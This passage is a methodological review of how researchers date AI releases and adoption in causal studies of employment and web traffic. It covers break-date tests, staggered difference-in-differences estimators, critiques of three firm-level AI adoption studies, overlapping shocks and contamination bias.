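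The result is more fragile than the placebo tests suggest. Zhang and colleagues apply Rambachan and Roth's bounds and find that the rise in comments stays significant only if M̄ is at most 0.3, well below the benchmark of 1. For the number of people commenting, the limit is 0.5. The choice of treatment date may partly explain these low limits. The gap was already rising between the May and August releases, and with an August date that rise counts as a departure from parallel trends. If the rise was an early effect of AI Overviews, the bounds understate how robust the result is.

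The study found that activity rose, which is evidence against one kind of harm to online communities. The gain faded after Google launched AI Mode, a conversational version of AI search, worldwide in August 2025, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero by November.

### Letting the data choose the date

A researcher can also search for the date. The simplest search splits a series at every possible date, fits one average before the split and another after it, and keeps the date that fits best. Andrews (1993) showed how to test whether the best split fits better than chance would produce. Bai and Perron (1998) extended the approach to several breaks. Their method estimates all the break dates together and tests whether one more break improves the fit enough to justify adding it.

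A date found by searching has to pass a stricter test than a date fixed in advance. With a fixed date, a 5% test finds a break in 5% of series that have none. Across ten dates with independent tests, the chance of at least one false break is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates are not independent, and Andrews's critical values allow for that. For a change in one coefficient, leaving out the first and last 15% of dates, the test statistic has to exceed about 8.7, compared with 3.84 for a date fixed in advance. The equivalent threshold for a t-statistic rises from 1.96 to about 2.9.

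Zivot and Andrews (1992) showed that choosing a break date after seeing the data matters even when the date marks a real event. In 1989, Perron had tested whether shocks to the US economy wear off or last, allowing for one break in each series, at either the 1929 crash or the 1973 oil shock. He chose those events knowing how the series had behaved. Zivot and Andrews instead searched for the break in each series and used stricter critical values. For many of the series, they found weaker evidence than Perron had that shocks wear off. The same concern applies to ChatGPT's release date if a researcher chooses it after seeing a graph in which employment falls from late 2022.

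Zhao and Berman ran a search of this kind on total daily visits to their 30 news sites. Their algorithm adds a break whenever the improvement in fit exceeds a set penalty. They then estimated the immediate shift in log visits at five of the dates it found:

| Detected break | Shift in log visits |
|---|---|
| 15 February 2022 | +0.011 |
| 1 April 2022 | −0.010 |
| 5 June 2022 | −0.011 |
| 3 September 2022 | +0.032 |
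| 16 January 2023 | −0.022 |

The last break came almost seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, which fits the idea that AI took readers away from news sites. But the search also found four breaks in the ten months before the release, and the September break was larger than the last one. If traffic shifts this often, a shift in January 2023 is not very surprising.

As a check, Zhao and Berman picked four placebo dates at random between 2019 and 2023 and found no significant shift at any of them. The comparison is unfair because the algorithm selected the five break dates for their shifts in traffic. A fairer check would be to run the whole search on earlier years and measure the largest shifts it finds. Their regressions also show that high or low traffic on one day tends to carry over to the next, and a search for changes in the average can mistake such runs for breaks.

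### How precise is a break date?

A search for a step gives a late date when the effect is a ramp. In the twelve-quarter ramp example, the best-fitting step is at quarter 9, two quarters after AI starts to have an effect. If a steady ramp starts halfway through the data and continues to the end, the best-fitting step comes a little over a third of the way through the ramp. Suppose AI began to reduce employment in December 2022 and the effect grew steadily for three years. With three years of earlier data, a search for a step would put the break around January 2024. A search for a change in slope would find the right month if there were no noise, but the researcher would have to know which shape to look for.

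Even for a true step, the date can be very uncertain. Bai (1997) derived an approximate 95% confidence interval for a single shift in an average with independent noise:

break date ± 11 × (standard deviation of the noise / size of the shift)² periods

| Size of the shift | 95% interval with monthly data |
|---|---|
| Twice the noise | About ±3 months |
| Equal to the noise | About ±11 months |
| Half the noise | About ±44 months |

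Adding years of data does not narrow the interval around an estimated break date, because only the months near the break help to locate it. Noise that persists from month to month widens the interval. If a search puts a break at January 2023 and the shift is as large as the noise, the interval runs from February 2022 to December 2023. That period includes the first US interest rate rises of 2022, the general release of Copilot, and the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The search can show that something changed during that time, but it can't separate the effects of these events.

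### Dating AI by its use

Choosing a treatment date to match a break in the outcome is circular. Suppose a search finds a break in employment in exposed jobs in January 2024, and the researcher then uses the date of an AI release near that month as the treatment date. The estimated effect will be too large on average, because the researcher chose the date for its large estimate. If ten dates have independent estimates and no true effect, the estimate furthest from zero will be more than 1.8 standard errors away about half the time. The match in timing isn't evidence that the release caused the break, since some release falls near almost any month.

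Searching for a break inflates the estimated effect at the date found. Researchers can avoid this by finding the break in half of the states and estimating the effect at that date in the other half, provided that noise in the two halves is unrelated. But splitting the states doesn't rule out a national shock, such as higher interest rates, which would produce the same break in both halves.

It is better to search for the break in a series that measures AI use, and only then look at employment. Because employment then plays no part in choosing the date, the study can fail to find harm, for example if use takes off in a month when nothing happens to employment. The robots.txt files have the same advantage, since they record when a site blocked crawlers, regardless of what happened to its traffic. Cerina and colleagues use a similar idea to decide which jobs are exposed. They find that the fall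 in postings is concentrated more in occupations where measured use of language models is high than in those where AI is merely capable of the work.

Usage series have problems too. A change in a survey can look like a break in AI use, as the US Census Bureau's broader question of November 2025 might. Firms may also adopt AI because they already plan to cut staff, in which case use and employment would break together even if AI had no effect on jobs. And use often grows gradually, with no clear break. The researcher can then date treatment to the month when use passes a threshold, such as a tenth of workers, as long as she sets the threshold before looking at employment. Programmers would pass it well before most other office workers, so one national date would be wrong for many occupations.

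## What do estimators for staggered adoption solve?

When researchers date AI by its use, each occupation or firm has its own treatment date, so adoption is staggered. Researchers usually analyze such data with two-way fixed effects, a regression with a constant for each unit and each period. If the effect of AI grows after adoption, this regression can show AI creating jobs even when it destroyed them at every firm that used it. Newer estimators correct that error, but they can't correct a wrong treatment date or remove the effect of whatever made a firm adopt AI when it did.

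### How two-way fixed effects gets the sign wrong

Suppose AI reduces a firm's employment by 1 in the period when the firm adopts it, and by 4 in the next period. Without AI, every firm would gain 2 employees between periods 1 and 2, and 1 more between periods 2 and 3. The table shows actual employment, with the effect of AI in brackets.

| Firms | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
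| Early adopters | 50 | 51 (−1) | 49 (−4) |
| Late adopters | 80 | 82 | 82 (−1) |
| Never adopters | 100 | 102 | 103 |

This comparison leaves out the never adopters for now. Between periods 1 and 2, the early adopters gained 1 employee and the late adopters, who did not yet have AI, gained 2. The difference is −1, which is the correct effect.

Between periods 2 and 3, the late adopters start using AI and their employment doesn't change, while employment at the early adopters falls by 2. Using the early adopters as the comparison group gives 0 − (−2) = +2, so AI appears to have created jobs at the late adopters. The early adopters are a bad comparison because AI was still changing their employment. Its effect on them went from −1 to −4, and subtracting that change of −3 from the effect of −1 on the late adopters gives +2.

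With equal numbers of early and late adopters, two-way fixed effects averages the two comparisons and gives +0.5. The true effects are −1, −4 and −1, an average of −2.

The error arises only if the effect changes over time. If AI had cut employment by 1 immediately and no further after that, employment at the early adopters would have moved in parallel with everyone else's between periods 2 and 3, and both comparisons would have given −1. A constant effect is unlikely for AI, because firms take time to learn how to use it and the models keep improving.

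### The Goodman-Bacon decomposition

Goodman-Bacon (2021) proved that the two-way fixed effects estimate is always a weighted average of two-group comparisons like these. Let k and l be groups of units that start treatment at the same time as each other, with k starting before l, and let 0 be the units that never start. Write β(a, b) for the difference-in-differences estimate with a as the treated group and b as the comparison group, and s(a, b) for its weight. Then:

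β = sum over every k of s(k, 0) × β(k, 0) + sum over every pair k, l of [s(k, l) × β(k, l) + s(l, k) × β(l, k)]

The term that causes trouble is β(l, k), which uses units that are already treated as the comparison group. The weights add up to 1. They depend on n, each group's share of all units, and D, the share of periods in which the group is treated:

| Comparison | Periods used | Weight is proportional to |
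|---|---|---|
| k with never-treated units | All | nₖ × n₀ × Dₖ × (1 − Dₖ) |
| k with l | Before l starts | nₖ × nₗ × (Dₖ − Dₗ) × (1 − Dₖ) |
| l with k | After k starts | nₖ × nₗ × Dₗ × (Dₖ − Dₗ) |

(This version applies when the data cover every unit in every period and the regression has no other control variables.)

Now bring the never adopters back, with as many firms in each group:

| Comparison | Estimate | Weight |
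|---|---|---|
| Early adopters with never adopters | −2.5 | 1/3 |
| Late adopters with never adopters | −1 | 1/3 |
| Early adopters with late adopters | −1 | 1/6 |
| Late adopters with early adopters | +2 | 1/6 |

The weighted average is −1, which now has the right sign but is only half the true average of −2. If the never adopters had been 90% of firms, the bad comparison would have had very little weight. So a researcher can calculate these weights first to see whether the problem is serious in her data.

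The weights depend on Dₖ × (1 − Dₖ), which is largest for a group that starts halfway through the data, regardless of how reliable each comparison is. Adding another year of data therefore changes the weights, and can change the estimate even if the effect of AI is the same.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020) instead worked out the weight on each individual effect. With only the early and late adopters, the regression puts a weight of 1 on the early adopters' first effect (−1), −½ on their second (−4) and ½ on the late adopters' effect (−1), so the estimate is −1 + 2 − 0.5 = +0.5. Because the weight on the −4 is negative, larger job losses at the early adopters in period 3 make the estimate more positive. If they had lost 10 jobs in that period instead of 4, the estimate would have been +3.5.

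Event studies that use the same kind of regression have a related problem. Sun and Abraham (2021) showed that when effects differ between groups, the estimate for one period, even a period before treatment, can pick up effects from other periods. A researcher could therefore see a pre-trend although the groups moved in parallel until they adopted, and wrongly conclude that her treatment dates were too late.

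### Four estimators that avoid the bad comparisons

The newer estimators are built on group-time effects. A group-time effect is the average effect, in one period, on the units that started treatment at one given time. Chen and colleagues, in their paper on efficient estimators, write it as:

ATT(g, t) = E[Yₜ(g) − Yₜ(∞) | G = g]

G is the period in which a unit starts treatment, Yₜ(g) is its outcome in period t if it starts in period g, and Yₜ(∞) is its outcome if it never starts. The three group-time effects in the example are ATT(2, 2) = −1, ATT(2, 3) = −4 and ATT(3, 3) = −1.

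**Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021)** estimate each group-time effect with its own difference-in-differences. They take the change in the group's outcome since the last period before it started and subtract the change over the same periods among units still untreated. For the early adopters in period 3, this gives (49 − 50) − (103 − 100) = −4. In *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions*, Ulloa-Pérez, Bair and colleagues (2025) explain that the comparison group can be the never-treated units alone or all units not yet treated. They also explain that if trends are parallel only among units with similar characteristics, the researcher can model either how outcomes change or how likely each unit is to start, and the estimate is sound if either model is right.

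**Sun and Abraham (2021)** run one regression with a separate coefficient for every combination of starting group and time since the start. They average the coefficients across groups, weighting each group by its share of the treated units. The comparison group is the never-treated units or, if there are none, the last group to start. In the example, this "interaction-weighted" estimator gives the same −1, −4 and −1.

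**De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020)** compare units that switch treatment between one period and the next with units whose treatment stays the same. Early adopters gained 1 in period 2 while the other firms gained 2, and late adopters gained nothing in period 3 while never adopters gained 1, so both comparisons give −1. This estimate is correct for the period of adoption but leaves out the later effect of −4. If AI takes years to affect employment, the estimate alone would make the harm look small, although later versions of the method follow switchers for longer. The method can handle firms that cancel their AI subscriptions, whereas the other three, in their standard form, assume that a treated unit stays treated.

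**Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2024)** use imputation. They fit the unit and period constants to untreated observations only, then use them to predict what each treated unit's outcome would have been without treatment. The early adopters started at 50 and untreated firms gained 3 by period 3, so the prediction is 53. Actual employment was 49, so the effect is −4. Imputation uses every earlier period as the baseline, so it relies on parallel trends in all of them. Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues note that two-stage difference-in-differences, a closely related method, allows no anticipation. Callaway and Sant'Anna's and Sun and Abraham's estimators can allow for a known period of anticipation.

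Even with correct group-time effects, researchers can get different overall estimates depending on how they average them. Averaging over the three treated observations gives −2. Averaging first by time since adoption gives −1 for the first period and −4 for the second, and the mean of those is −2.5. Both are correct, but the first weights each observation equally and the second weights each period since adoption equally, so a study should state which weights it uses. The −4 also comes only from the early adopters. If late adopters respond less to AI, part of the apparent growth in the effect comes from their absence from the second-period average.

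These estimators also need more data. When Chen and colleagues reanalysed a study of hospital stays and medical bills, alternative estimators would often have needed samples at least 30% larger to match the precision of their method, which gives more weight to the more informative baselines and comparison groups. Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues ran simulations modelled on a Hawaiian insurer's payment scheme, which groups of doctors joined at different times. The methods performed poorly with few groups and improved with more. A study of AI that assigns one date to each of 22 broad occupations would probably have the same problem, however many workers it covers.

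### What all four still need

Estimators for staggered adoption first require a correct treatment date for each unit, because firms that adopted before their recorded date contaminate both the treated and comparison groups.

These estimators also need units that are still untreated. In the example without never adopters, every firm is treated by period 3, so we can't estimate what would have happened without AI in that period. Chen and colleagues use the last group to start treatment as the comparison, and drop all data from the point when it starts. In the example, that leaves periods 1 and 2, which are enough to estimate the early adopters' −1 but not the −4. Real studies have the same problem as AI spreads, because long-run effects become harder to estimate and the firms still without AI become a less typical comparison group.

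The hardest requirement to meet is that the timing of adoption be unrelated to how units would have changed without treatment. Suppose AI has no effect on employment, but firms tend to buy it just after winning a large contract, which makes their employment grow 3% faster per quarter than at other firms. If employment at the two groups moved in parallel until the contract, an event study using any of these methods would show no pre-trend, followed by gains of about 3%, 6%, 9% and 12% that look like an effect of AI but come from the contract.

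None of these estimators creates variation in treatment dates when everyone is treated on one day. If a study dates treatment in all occupations to ChatGPT's release and compares high exposure with low exposure, there is only one starting group. The study never makes the bad comparison between late and early adopters, so the four methods amount to an ordinary difference-in-differences and don't make the study more credible. Dating each occupation's treatment to when its AI use passes a threshold would stagger the dates, but the researcher would then have to argue that the occupations that passed it first weren't already on a different trend.

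### Three studies of firms and workers that adopted AI

Three recent studies measure adoption itself. Kharazian and colleagues find that employment grew at firms that spent heavily on AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025, revised May 2026) find in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* that junior employment fell at adopting firms. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) find almost no change in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*.

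| | US firms' AI spending | US firms' vacancies | Danish survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | First of three months in a row with at least $100 of AI spending | First vacancy for someone to build generative AI into the firm's work | Worker uses chatbots, or employer encourages it, in late 2024 |
| Treatment date | Different for each firm | Early 2023 for all adopters in one version, the first vacancy in another | November 2022 for everyone |
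| Comparison group | Firms with similar AI spending that adopt later | Firms that never posted such a vacancy, in the main version | Non-users, or workplaces that don't encourage use |
| Main result | Employment up 10.2% at heavy spenders, no clear change at the rest | Junior employment down 8–9% | No effect on earnings or hours above about 2% |

#### Spending on AI

Kharazian and colleagues link payments made through Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, to employment records that Revelio Labs builds from online professional profiles. All three authors work for Ramp or Revelio Labs. The data cover 21,559 US firms, of which 5,633 adopted AI. Requiring three months of spending in a row keeps a firm from counting as an adopter just because an employee tried a tool once.

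Median growth among adopters in the year before adoption was 6.0%, compared with 1.6% for firms that never adopted. Among adopters, 34% had venture capital funding, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted. Kharazian and colleagues therefore use later adopters as the comparison group, following Callaway and Sant'Anna. They also divide adopters by AI spending per employee in the first three months. The top third, the heavy spenders, averaged $33.67 a month per employee, and the rest $2.78.

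The choice of comparison group matters a great deal:

| Adopters | Compared with later adopters | Compared with never adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Light spenders | −0.6% | +6.5% |
| Heavy spenders | +10.2% | +12.6% |

The comparison with never adopters shows clear pre-trends. For light spenders, all 11 tested monthly estimates before adoption differ significantly from zero. With later adopters as the comparison group, none of these estimates do, and the apparent effect disappears. Selection into adoption can therefore account for the whole 6.5%.

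The result for heavy spenders is less secure. Even when they are compared with later adopters, 3 of their 11 early estimates are significant, while about one in twenty would be significant by chance alone. The 10.2% is also an average over the two years after adoption. The estimated gain was 2% after three months, 21% after a year and 57% after two years. Weighting each month since adoption equally would roughly double the average, to about 21%, because the published figure gives more weight to the early months, which have data from more firms.

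AI probably did not cause all of this growth. Heavy spenders had 27 employees on average, so they initially spent about $900 a month on AI, and growth of 57% would mean about 15 more staff. A simpler explanation for at least part of the growth is that start-ups raise money, buy AI tools and then hire. Their growth would begin after the recorded adoption date, so flat pre-trends could not rule this out. Using later adopters as the comparison group doesn't solve the problem, because many of them may not have raised their money yet.

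The study sorts firms by their spending after adoption divided by their number of employees before adoption, which could add to the bias. A firm that expands quickly buys more subscriptions, but its spending is still divided by its original number of employees, so it is more likely to count as a heavy spender. This can't explain much of the early result, since employment was only 2% higher after three months, but firms that planned to expand may also have spent more from the start.

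Kharazian and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that a young person choosing between otherwise similar firms should pick the one using AI. The gain is statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media.

#### Vacancies for AI integrators

Hosseini and Lichtinger also use Revelio data, but for 281,111 US firms. They searched 199 million job postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", then used a language model to pick out those for "GenAI integrators", people who would build or run generative AI systems within the firm. They count a firm as an adopter if it posted at least one such job. By this rule, 10,433 firms are adopters, with 3.7% of the firms in the sample and 16% of the jobs.

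This adoption rule misses a firm whose staff all use ChatGPT but which never advertises for an integrator. Hosseini and Lichtinger expect this to shrink their estimates. They tried a broader rule that also counts firms where a worker's online profile describes integration work. It identifies 38,441 adopters, almost four times as many, and gives a similar fall in junior employment relative to senior employment.

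The main comparison counts a firm as an adopter for the whole period if it ever posted such a vacancy. Junior employment at these firms moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms until the end of 2022, then fell by about 9% within six quarters. The staggered version treats each firm's first posting as its adoption date and uses Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. Junior employment was flat for the eight quarters before the posting, started to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower eight quarters after it.

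The two results are inconsistent, although they look similar. By the paper's monthly counts, fewer than a fifth of the eventual adopters had posted an integrator vacancy by the end of March 2023, when the 9% fall was already under way. Suppose junior employment at every adopter followed the staggered estimates, with no change for two quarters and then a steady fall to −8%. With about 400 new adopters a month from January 2023, the average fall across all eventual adopters would have been only about 2% by the third quarter of 2024.

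So most of the 9% fall must have happened at firms before their recorded adoption date, or within two quarters of it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. That would explain the early fall, but it should also have produced a pre-trend in the staggered version, which has none. Both results could hold if the staggered version mainly compared early adopters with later ones, because a fall common to both groups would cancel out. But the paper describes comparing adopting firms with non-adopting ones. Until someone resolves this, the 9% is stronger evidence that a certain kind of firm employed fewer junior staff after 2022 than it is that adopting AI was the cause.

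The bad comparisons in Goodman-Bacon's decomposition can't be the explanation. More than 96% of the firms never adopted, so comparisons between late and early adopters would have almost no weight even in a two-way fixed effects regression.

The results for senior staff are also less clear than the paper suggests. In the staggered version, senior employment at adopters rose by about 10% relative to other firms over the eight quarters before the first posting, then stayed roughly level. Hosseini and Lichtinger interpret this as showing no break. But if the earlier growth had continued, senior employment would have risen by about another 10% over the next eight quarters. Adopters may have slowed their hiring at every level, which would weaken the argument that AI replaces junior staff in particular.

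Most of the fall in junior employment came from reduced hiring. Adopters hired 4.0 fewer junior workers per quarter relative to other firms, which the paper describes as a reduction of about 80% from a base of 5.06. That base is close to the average for all firms, but adopters hired about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them junior. Relative to adopters' own junior hiring, the reduction is closer to 25%.

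#### Chatbots in Danish workplaces

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations that are highly exposed to AI, including software development, teaching, accountancy and customer support. They then linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024.

Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users if their employer encouraged use and about 4% more if not, and the gaps were just as large before ChatGPT's release. After subtracting these earlier gaps, Humlum and Vestergaard find no effect on earnings and rule out changes larger than 2% in either direction.

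Total hours did not change at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, relative to other workplaces, again to within 2%. The share of early-career workers didn't change relative to other workplaces either, to within a third of a percentage point. Across the occupations studied, that share fell by about 0.6 points. About 43% of workplaces encouraged use, so adoption could account for at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points of the fall. Like any relative comparison, this one would miss a cut in hiring that employers in both groups made because they expected AI to improve.

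The survey did not record when each worker began using chatbots, so everyone has the same treatment date, November 2022. Wrong dates can't bias the estimate for the final month, December 2024, because November 2022 is a clean baseline for ChatGPT and everyone in the user group had started by that final month. The estimate shows no effect on earnings and rules out changes of more than 3%. Some people had used chatbots only briefly by December 2024, but those who were already using them in the 2023 survey show no effect either.

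The 2% limit is slightly less reliable than the 3% limit because it comes from a regression that also fits a separate trend for users over the whole period, and that trend can absorb part of a slow effect.

### How far do the dates explain the disagreement?

The gap between the American spending study and the Danish one mostly disappears once we account for the size of the firms. Heavy spenders had 27 employees on average and light spenders had 193, so the heavy spenders employed only about 5% of the people working at adopting firms. If each group's estimate applies to all its employees, the combined effect is:

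0.055 × 10.2% + 0.945 × (−0.6%) ≈ 0%

Kharazian and colleagues give a firm with ten employees the same weight as one with a thousand, which is reasonable for a question about firms. But their data suggest that total employment, the relevant measure for a question about jobs, stayed roughly the same, as in Denmark.

The two American studies' results for junior staff differ less than their headlines suggest. Both use employment records from the same company and define junior jobs the same way. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters have 546 employees on average, which makes them much more like the light spenders than the heavy ones. Entry-level employment at the light spenders changed by −1.7% on average over two years, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5% to +2%. Hosseini and Lichtinger's 8% fall is the effect after eight quarters. If it built up steadily from the third quarter, the average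 over the whole period is about −3%, well within that interval. Entry-level workers' share of staff at the light spenders also fell slightly, by 0.5 percentage points.

The fall in junior employment in the US still conflicts with the Danish result. If early-career workers are about 8% of staff, an 8% fall in their number would lower their share by about 0.6 percentage points, almost twice the largest drop that Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates allow. The choice of treatment date is unlikely to explain the difference, since the Danish estimates show no effect even two years after ChatGPT's release.

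The setting could be the reason, because many people in the Danish comparison group used AI. Where employers offered no encouragement, training or company chatbot, 41% of workers had used chatbots at work, compared with 76% where employers only encouraged it. If encouragement matters only through use, the effect of use is the effect of encouragement divided by this difference of 35 percentage points. A limit of 0.33 points on the effect of encouragement then becomes a limit of about 0.9 points on the effect of use, which is too wide to rule out the American result. But what Hosseini and Lichtinger measure is arguably closer to an employer's policy than to a worker's own use, and the tighter limit of 0.33 points applies to the policy.

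The two studies also select different kinds of adopter. Observable characteristics of Danish firms explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation, so employers that encouraged chatbots looked much like those that didn't. American firms that advertised for AI integrators were five times as large as other firms and nearly four times as likely to be in the information sector. A firm also has to be recruiting to count as an adopter in the American study, and one that posts hundreds of vacancies is more likely to include one for an AI integrator. Some of these firms may have been at a hiring peak that would have passed even if they hadn't adopted AI.

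Selection therefore seems a more likely source of the remaining disagreement than dating, though nobody has tested this directly. Researchers could use Ramp's records to test it by picking an ordinary type of software with no AI in it, dating each firm's adoption by the same rule of three months and $100, and estimating the effect on employment in the same way. If employment also rose by about 10% at the firms that spent the most on that software, the growth at heavy AI spenders would probably have little to do with AI.

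None of the three studies can show much about the coding agents that became useful around November 2025. The Danish data end in December 2024 and the vacancy data in March 2025. Kharazian and colleagues have data up to February 2026, but a firm needs three months of AI spending to count as an adopter, so the last group of adopters starts in December 2025. From then on, their main comparison has no untreated firms left.

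## How can overlapping releases and other shocks be told apart?

A study that follows jobs from 2021 to 2026 covers several important AI releases, a steep rise in interest rates and the end of a hiring boom. Several of these events can affect the estimate, whichever treatment date the researcher picks.

Suppose a researcher measures the employment gap between exposed and less exposed jobs for twelve quarters. The gap is 0 for the first four quarters, −2 for the next four because of release A, and −6 for the last four because release B lowers it by a further 4. If she uses A as the treatment date, the average gap is 0 before and −4 after, so she estimates an effect of −4. If she uses B, the averages are −1 and −6, and she estimates −5. The first estimate overstates A's effect, the second overstates B's, and neither equals their combined effect of −6. A regression with a variable for each date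 recovers the separate effects of −2 and −4 because it compares each period with the one before it.

Now add a shock unrelated to AI, such as higher interest rates, which lowers the gap by 1 from the quarter of release A onwards:

| What happened | Dated at A | Dated at B | Both dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases A and B | −4 | −5 | −2 and −4 |
| The same, plus a shock of −1 that starts with A | −5 | −5.5 | −3 and −4 |

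The estimate for B is still right because the shock's effect is the same just before and just after B comes out. The estimate for A now includes the shock, and choosing a different treatment date wouldn't remove it. An effect of −2 for A and −1 for the shock fits these data exactly as well as 0 and −3, or −4 and +1.

The two-date regression also assumes that A's effect stays the same once B is out. If B has no effect and A's effect grows by 0.5 per quarter, the average gap is −1.25 over the first four quarters after A and −3.25 over the next four. The regression then gives −1.25 for A and −2 for B.

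### When can two shocks be separated?

Two shocks can be separated only if they differ in their timing, in whom they affect, or in the outcomes they predict.

A small difference in timing may not be enough to separate the effects of two releases. If the gap has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 each quarter, the standard error of A's effect in the two-date regression is √(1/quarters before A + 1/quarters between A and B). With four quarters before A and four between the releases, it is 0.71. With four before A and only one between, it is 1.12. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, so quarterly data have about one quarter that shows ChatGPT's effect alone.

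If the timing is identical, the researcher can look for jobs that only one of the shocks affects:

| Change in employment | Sensitive to interest rates | Not sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to AI | −3 | −2 |
| Not exposed | −1 | 0 |

AI accounts for −2 in either column, and interest rates for −1 in either row. This separation works if the two effects add up. If firms under pressure from interest rates also turned to AI sooner, the top left figure might be −4 instead of −3, and the extra −1 would come from the two causes acting together. The comparison also needs enough jobs that are exposed to one shock but not the other. If AI exposure and interest-rate sensitivity have a correlation of 0.9 across occupations, the standard error of AI's effect is 1/√(1 − 0.9²) = 2.3 times what it would be with no correlation.

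When the same people or firms face both shocks, comparing outcomes that the shocks affect differently can help tell them apart. Employment should fall both at a firm that automates some of its work and at a firm whose customers can no longer afford to borrow, but the first should produce about as much as before, while the second produces less because its sales fall. The comparison with the supervised ALEKS test used the same idea, since a general gain in speed would have shown up on that test too.

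A coinciding shock can make estimates misleading, as an example from the stock market shows. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) revisits a study of politically connected firms around the announcement of a new Treasury Secretary in 2008. The original estimates suggested that the connections were worth a lot. But the announcement came during the financial crisis, when daily returns exceeded 6% on several of the days studied.

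The usual method predicts a share's return from its past sensitivity to the market, so any error in the estimated sensitivity is multiplied by the size of the market's move. If the true sensitivity is 1.5 and the estimate is 1.2, the prediction is off by 0.15 percentage points when the market rises 0.5%, and by 1.8 points when it rises 6%. When Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu compared the connected firms with combinations of other shares that had previously moved like them, the effect disappeared.

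They found no such problem in short-run estimates of what happens when a share joins the S&P 500 index. Shares join on many different dates, seemingly at random, so errors of this kind average out. Such errors can't average out in a study of ChatGPT's release, because it has only one date.

### Contamination bias

Putting several treatments into one regression can create a new bias, even if a researcher assigns them at random. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2024), in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, call it contamination bias, because the estimate for one treatment picks up the effects of another. In their example, two schools of equal size randomly assign pupils to a small class, a class with a teaching aide, or neither:

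| | Small class | Teaching aide | Neither | True effect of small class | True effect of aide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First school | 5% | 45% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Second school | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 | 1 |

A regression with one variable for each treatment and one for the school estimates the effect of small classes as −0.47, although the true effect is zero for every pupil.

This happens because the regression estimates a single aide effect for both schools. Suppose pupils with neither treatment score 0 at both schools. The best-fitting aide effect is then 0.29, which is far too low for the second school, so the regression estimates that school's baseline as 0.53 instead of 0. Most pupils in small classes attend the second school and score 0, so small classes look harmful compared with the inflated baseline.

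The same thing could happen if the groups were industries instead of schools and the treatments were two AI tools. If a coding assistant cut employment at software firms but not at banks, a regression that included both the assistant and a chatbot could show an effect of the chatbot that it didn't have.

The bias disappears if the aide has the same effect in both schools, or if each school assigns the two treatments independently, so that some pupils get both. Otherwise, the simplest remedy is to study one treatment at a time. Dropping the pupils with aides and comparing small classes with ordinary ones within each school gives the correct answer of zero. Another remedy is to let each treatment's effect differ between schools and then average the effects. Both remedies need each school to have some pupils who get the treatment being studied and some who get neither, but a worldwide release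 leaves no untreated group.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reanalysed six randomised experiments and three observational studies of racial disparities. They found substantial contamination bias in two of the three observational studies and no evidence of it in the experiments, where assignment shares varied less and so left less room for contamination. Studies of AI adoption are more like the observational group, because the mix of tools differs between firms and isn't randomly assigned.

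An event study is also a regression with many treatments, because each period before or after a release has its own variable (a lead or a lag). The false pre-trends that Sun and Abraham described are one form of contamination bias. Several releases make the problem worse. If every unit gets release A in quarter 5 and release B in quarter 9, "four quarters after A" and "the quarter of B" are always the same quarter, and no regression can estimate both effects.

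A researcher who leaves B out gets estimates of −2 for four quarters and then −6, which look like a delayed effect of A. Similarly, if an event study around ChatGPT's release omits later AI models, a larger estimate for 2025 could mean that ChatGPT's effect had grown or that newer models had their own effect.

Researchers could separate the effects of A and B by using firms that had A but never got B. Suppose that by quarter 12 the gap is −6 at firms with both and −3 at firms with only A. If both groups would have responded to A in the same way, then A's effect has grown to −3 and B's effect is also −3, instead of the −2 and −4 from the two-date regression.

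### Using a dose instead of a date

A researcher can also replace the date with a dose, such as the share of workers who use AI in each quarter. Take the example with the unrelated shock, in which the gap is 0, then −3, then −7. Suppose AI use in exposed jobs, relative to other jobs, is 0, then 10, then 30 percentage points. If the effect is proportional to use and the shock is constant, then:

- 10 × effect per point + shock = −3
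- 30 × effect per point + shock = −7

The solution is −0.2 per point of use and −1 for the shock, which are the correct values. We can separate the two effects because use tripled while the shock stayed the same. But if interest rates kept rising and the shock doubled to −2 in quarter 9, the last gap would be −8, and the same calculation would overstate the effect of AI at −0.25 per point.

Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021) show in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* that, if some units get no treatment, ordinary parallel trends are enough to estimate the effect of each dose on the units that received it. Comparing a higher dose with a lower one also requires what they call strong parallel trends, meaning that high-dose units would have changed as much as low-dose units did if they had received the low dose.

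Suppose light AI use cuts employment by 1% at firms that use it lightly. At heavy users, which have more work that AI can do, light use would have cut employment by 4%, and their actual heavy use cuts it by 5%. The comparison between the two groups then breaks down as follows:

difference between heavy and light users = effect of the extra use on heavy users + (effect of light use on heavy users − effect of light use on light users)

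−4 = −1 + (−4 − (−1))

The extra use caused a 1% loss for the heavy users, but the comparison suggests 4%. The difference is selection bias, which the strong parallel trends assumption sets to zero. Callaway and colleagues point out that checking pre-trends doesn't help, because it can't distinguish strong parallel trends from ordinary parallel trends.

Most researchers estimate dose effects by multiplying the dose by a variable that is 0 before the treatment date and 1 afterwards. Even under strong parallel trends, the resulting slope gives most weight to doses near the average. Callaway and colleagues use a 1983 Medicare reform to show how much this weighting can matter. The reform ended a subsidy for hospitals' labour costs but kept one for capital such as equipment, and hospitals with more Medicare patients received a larger dose.

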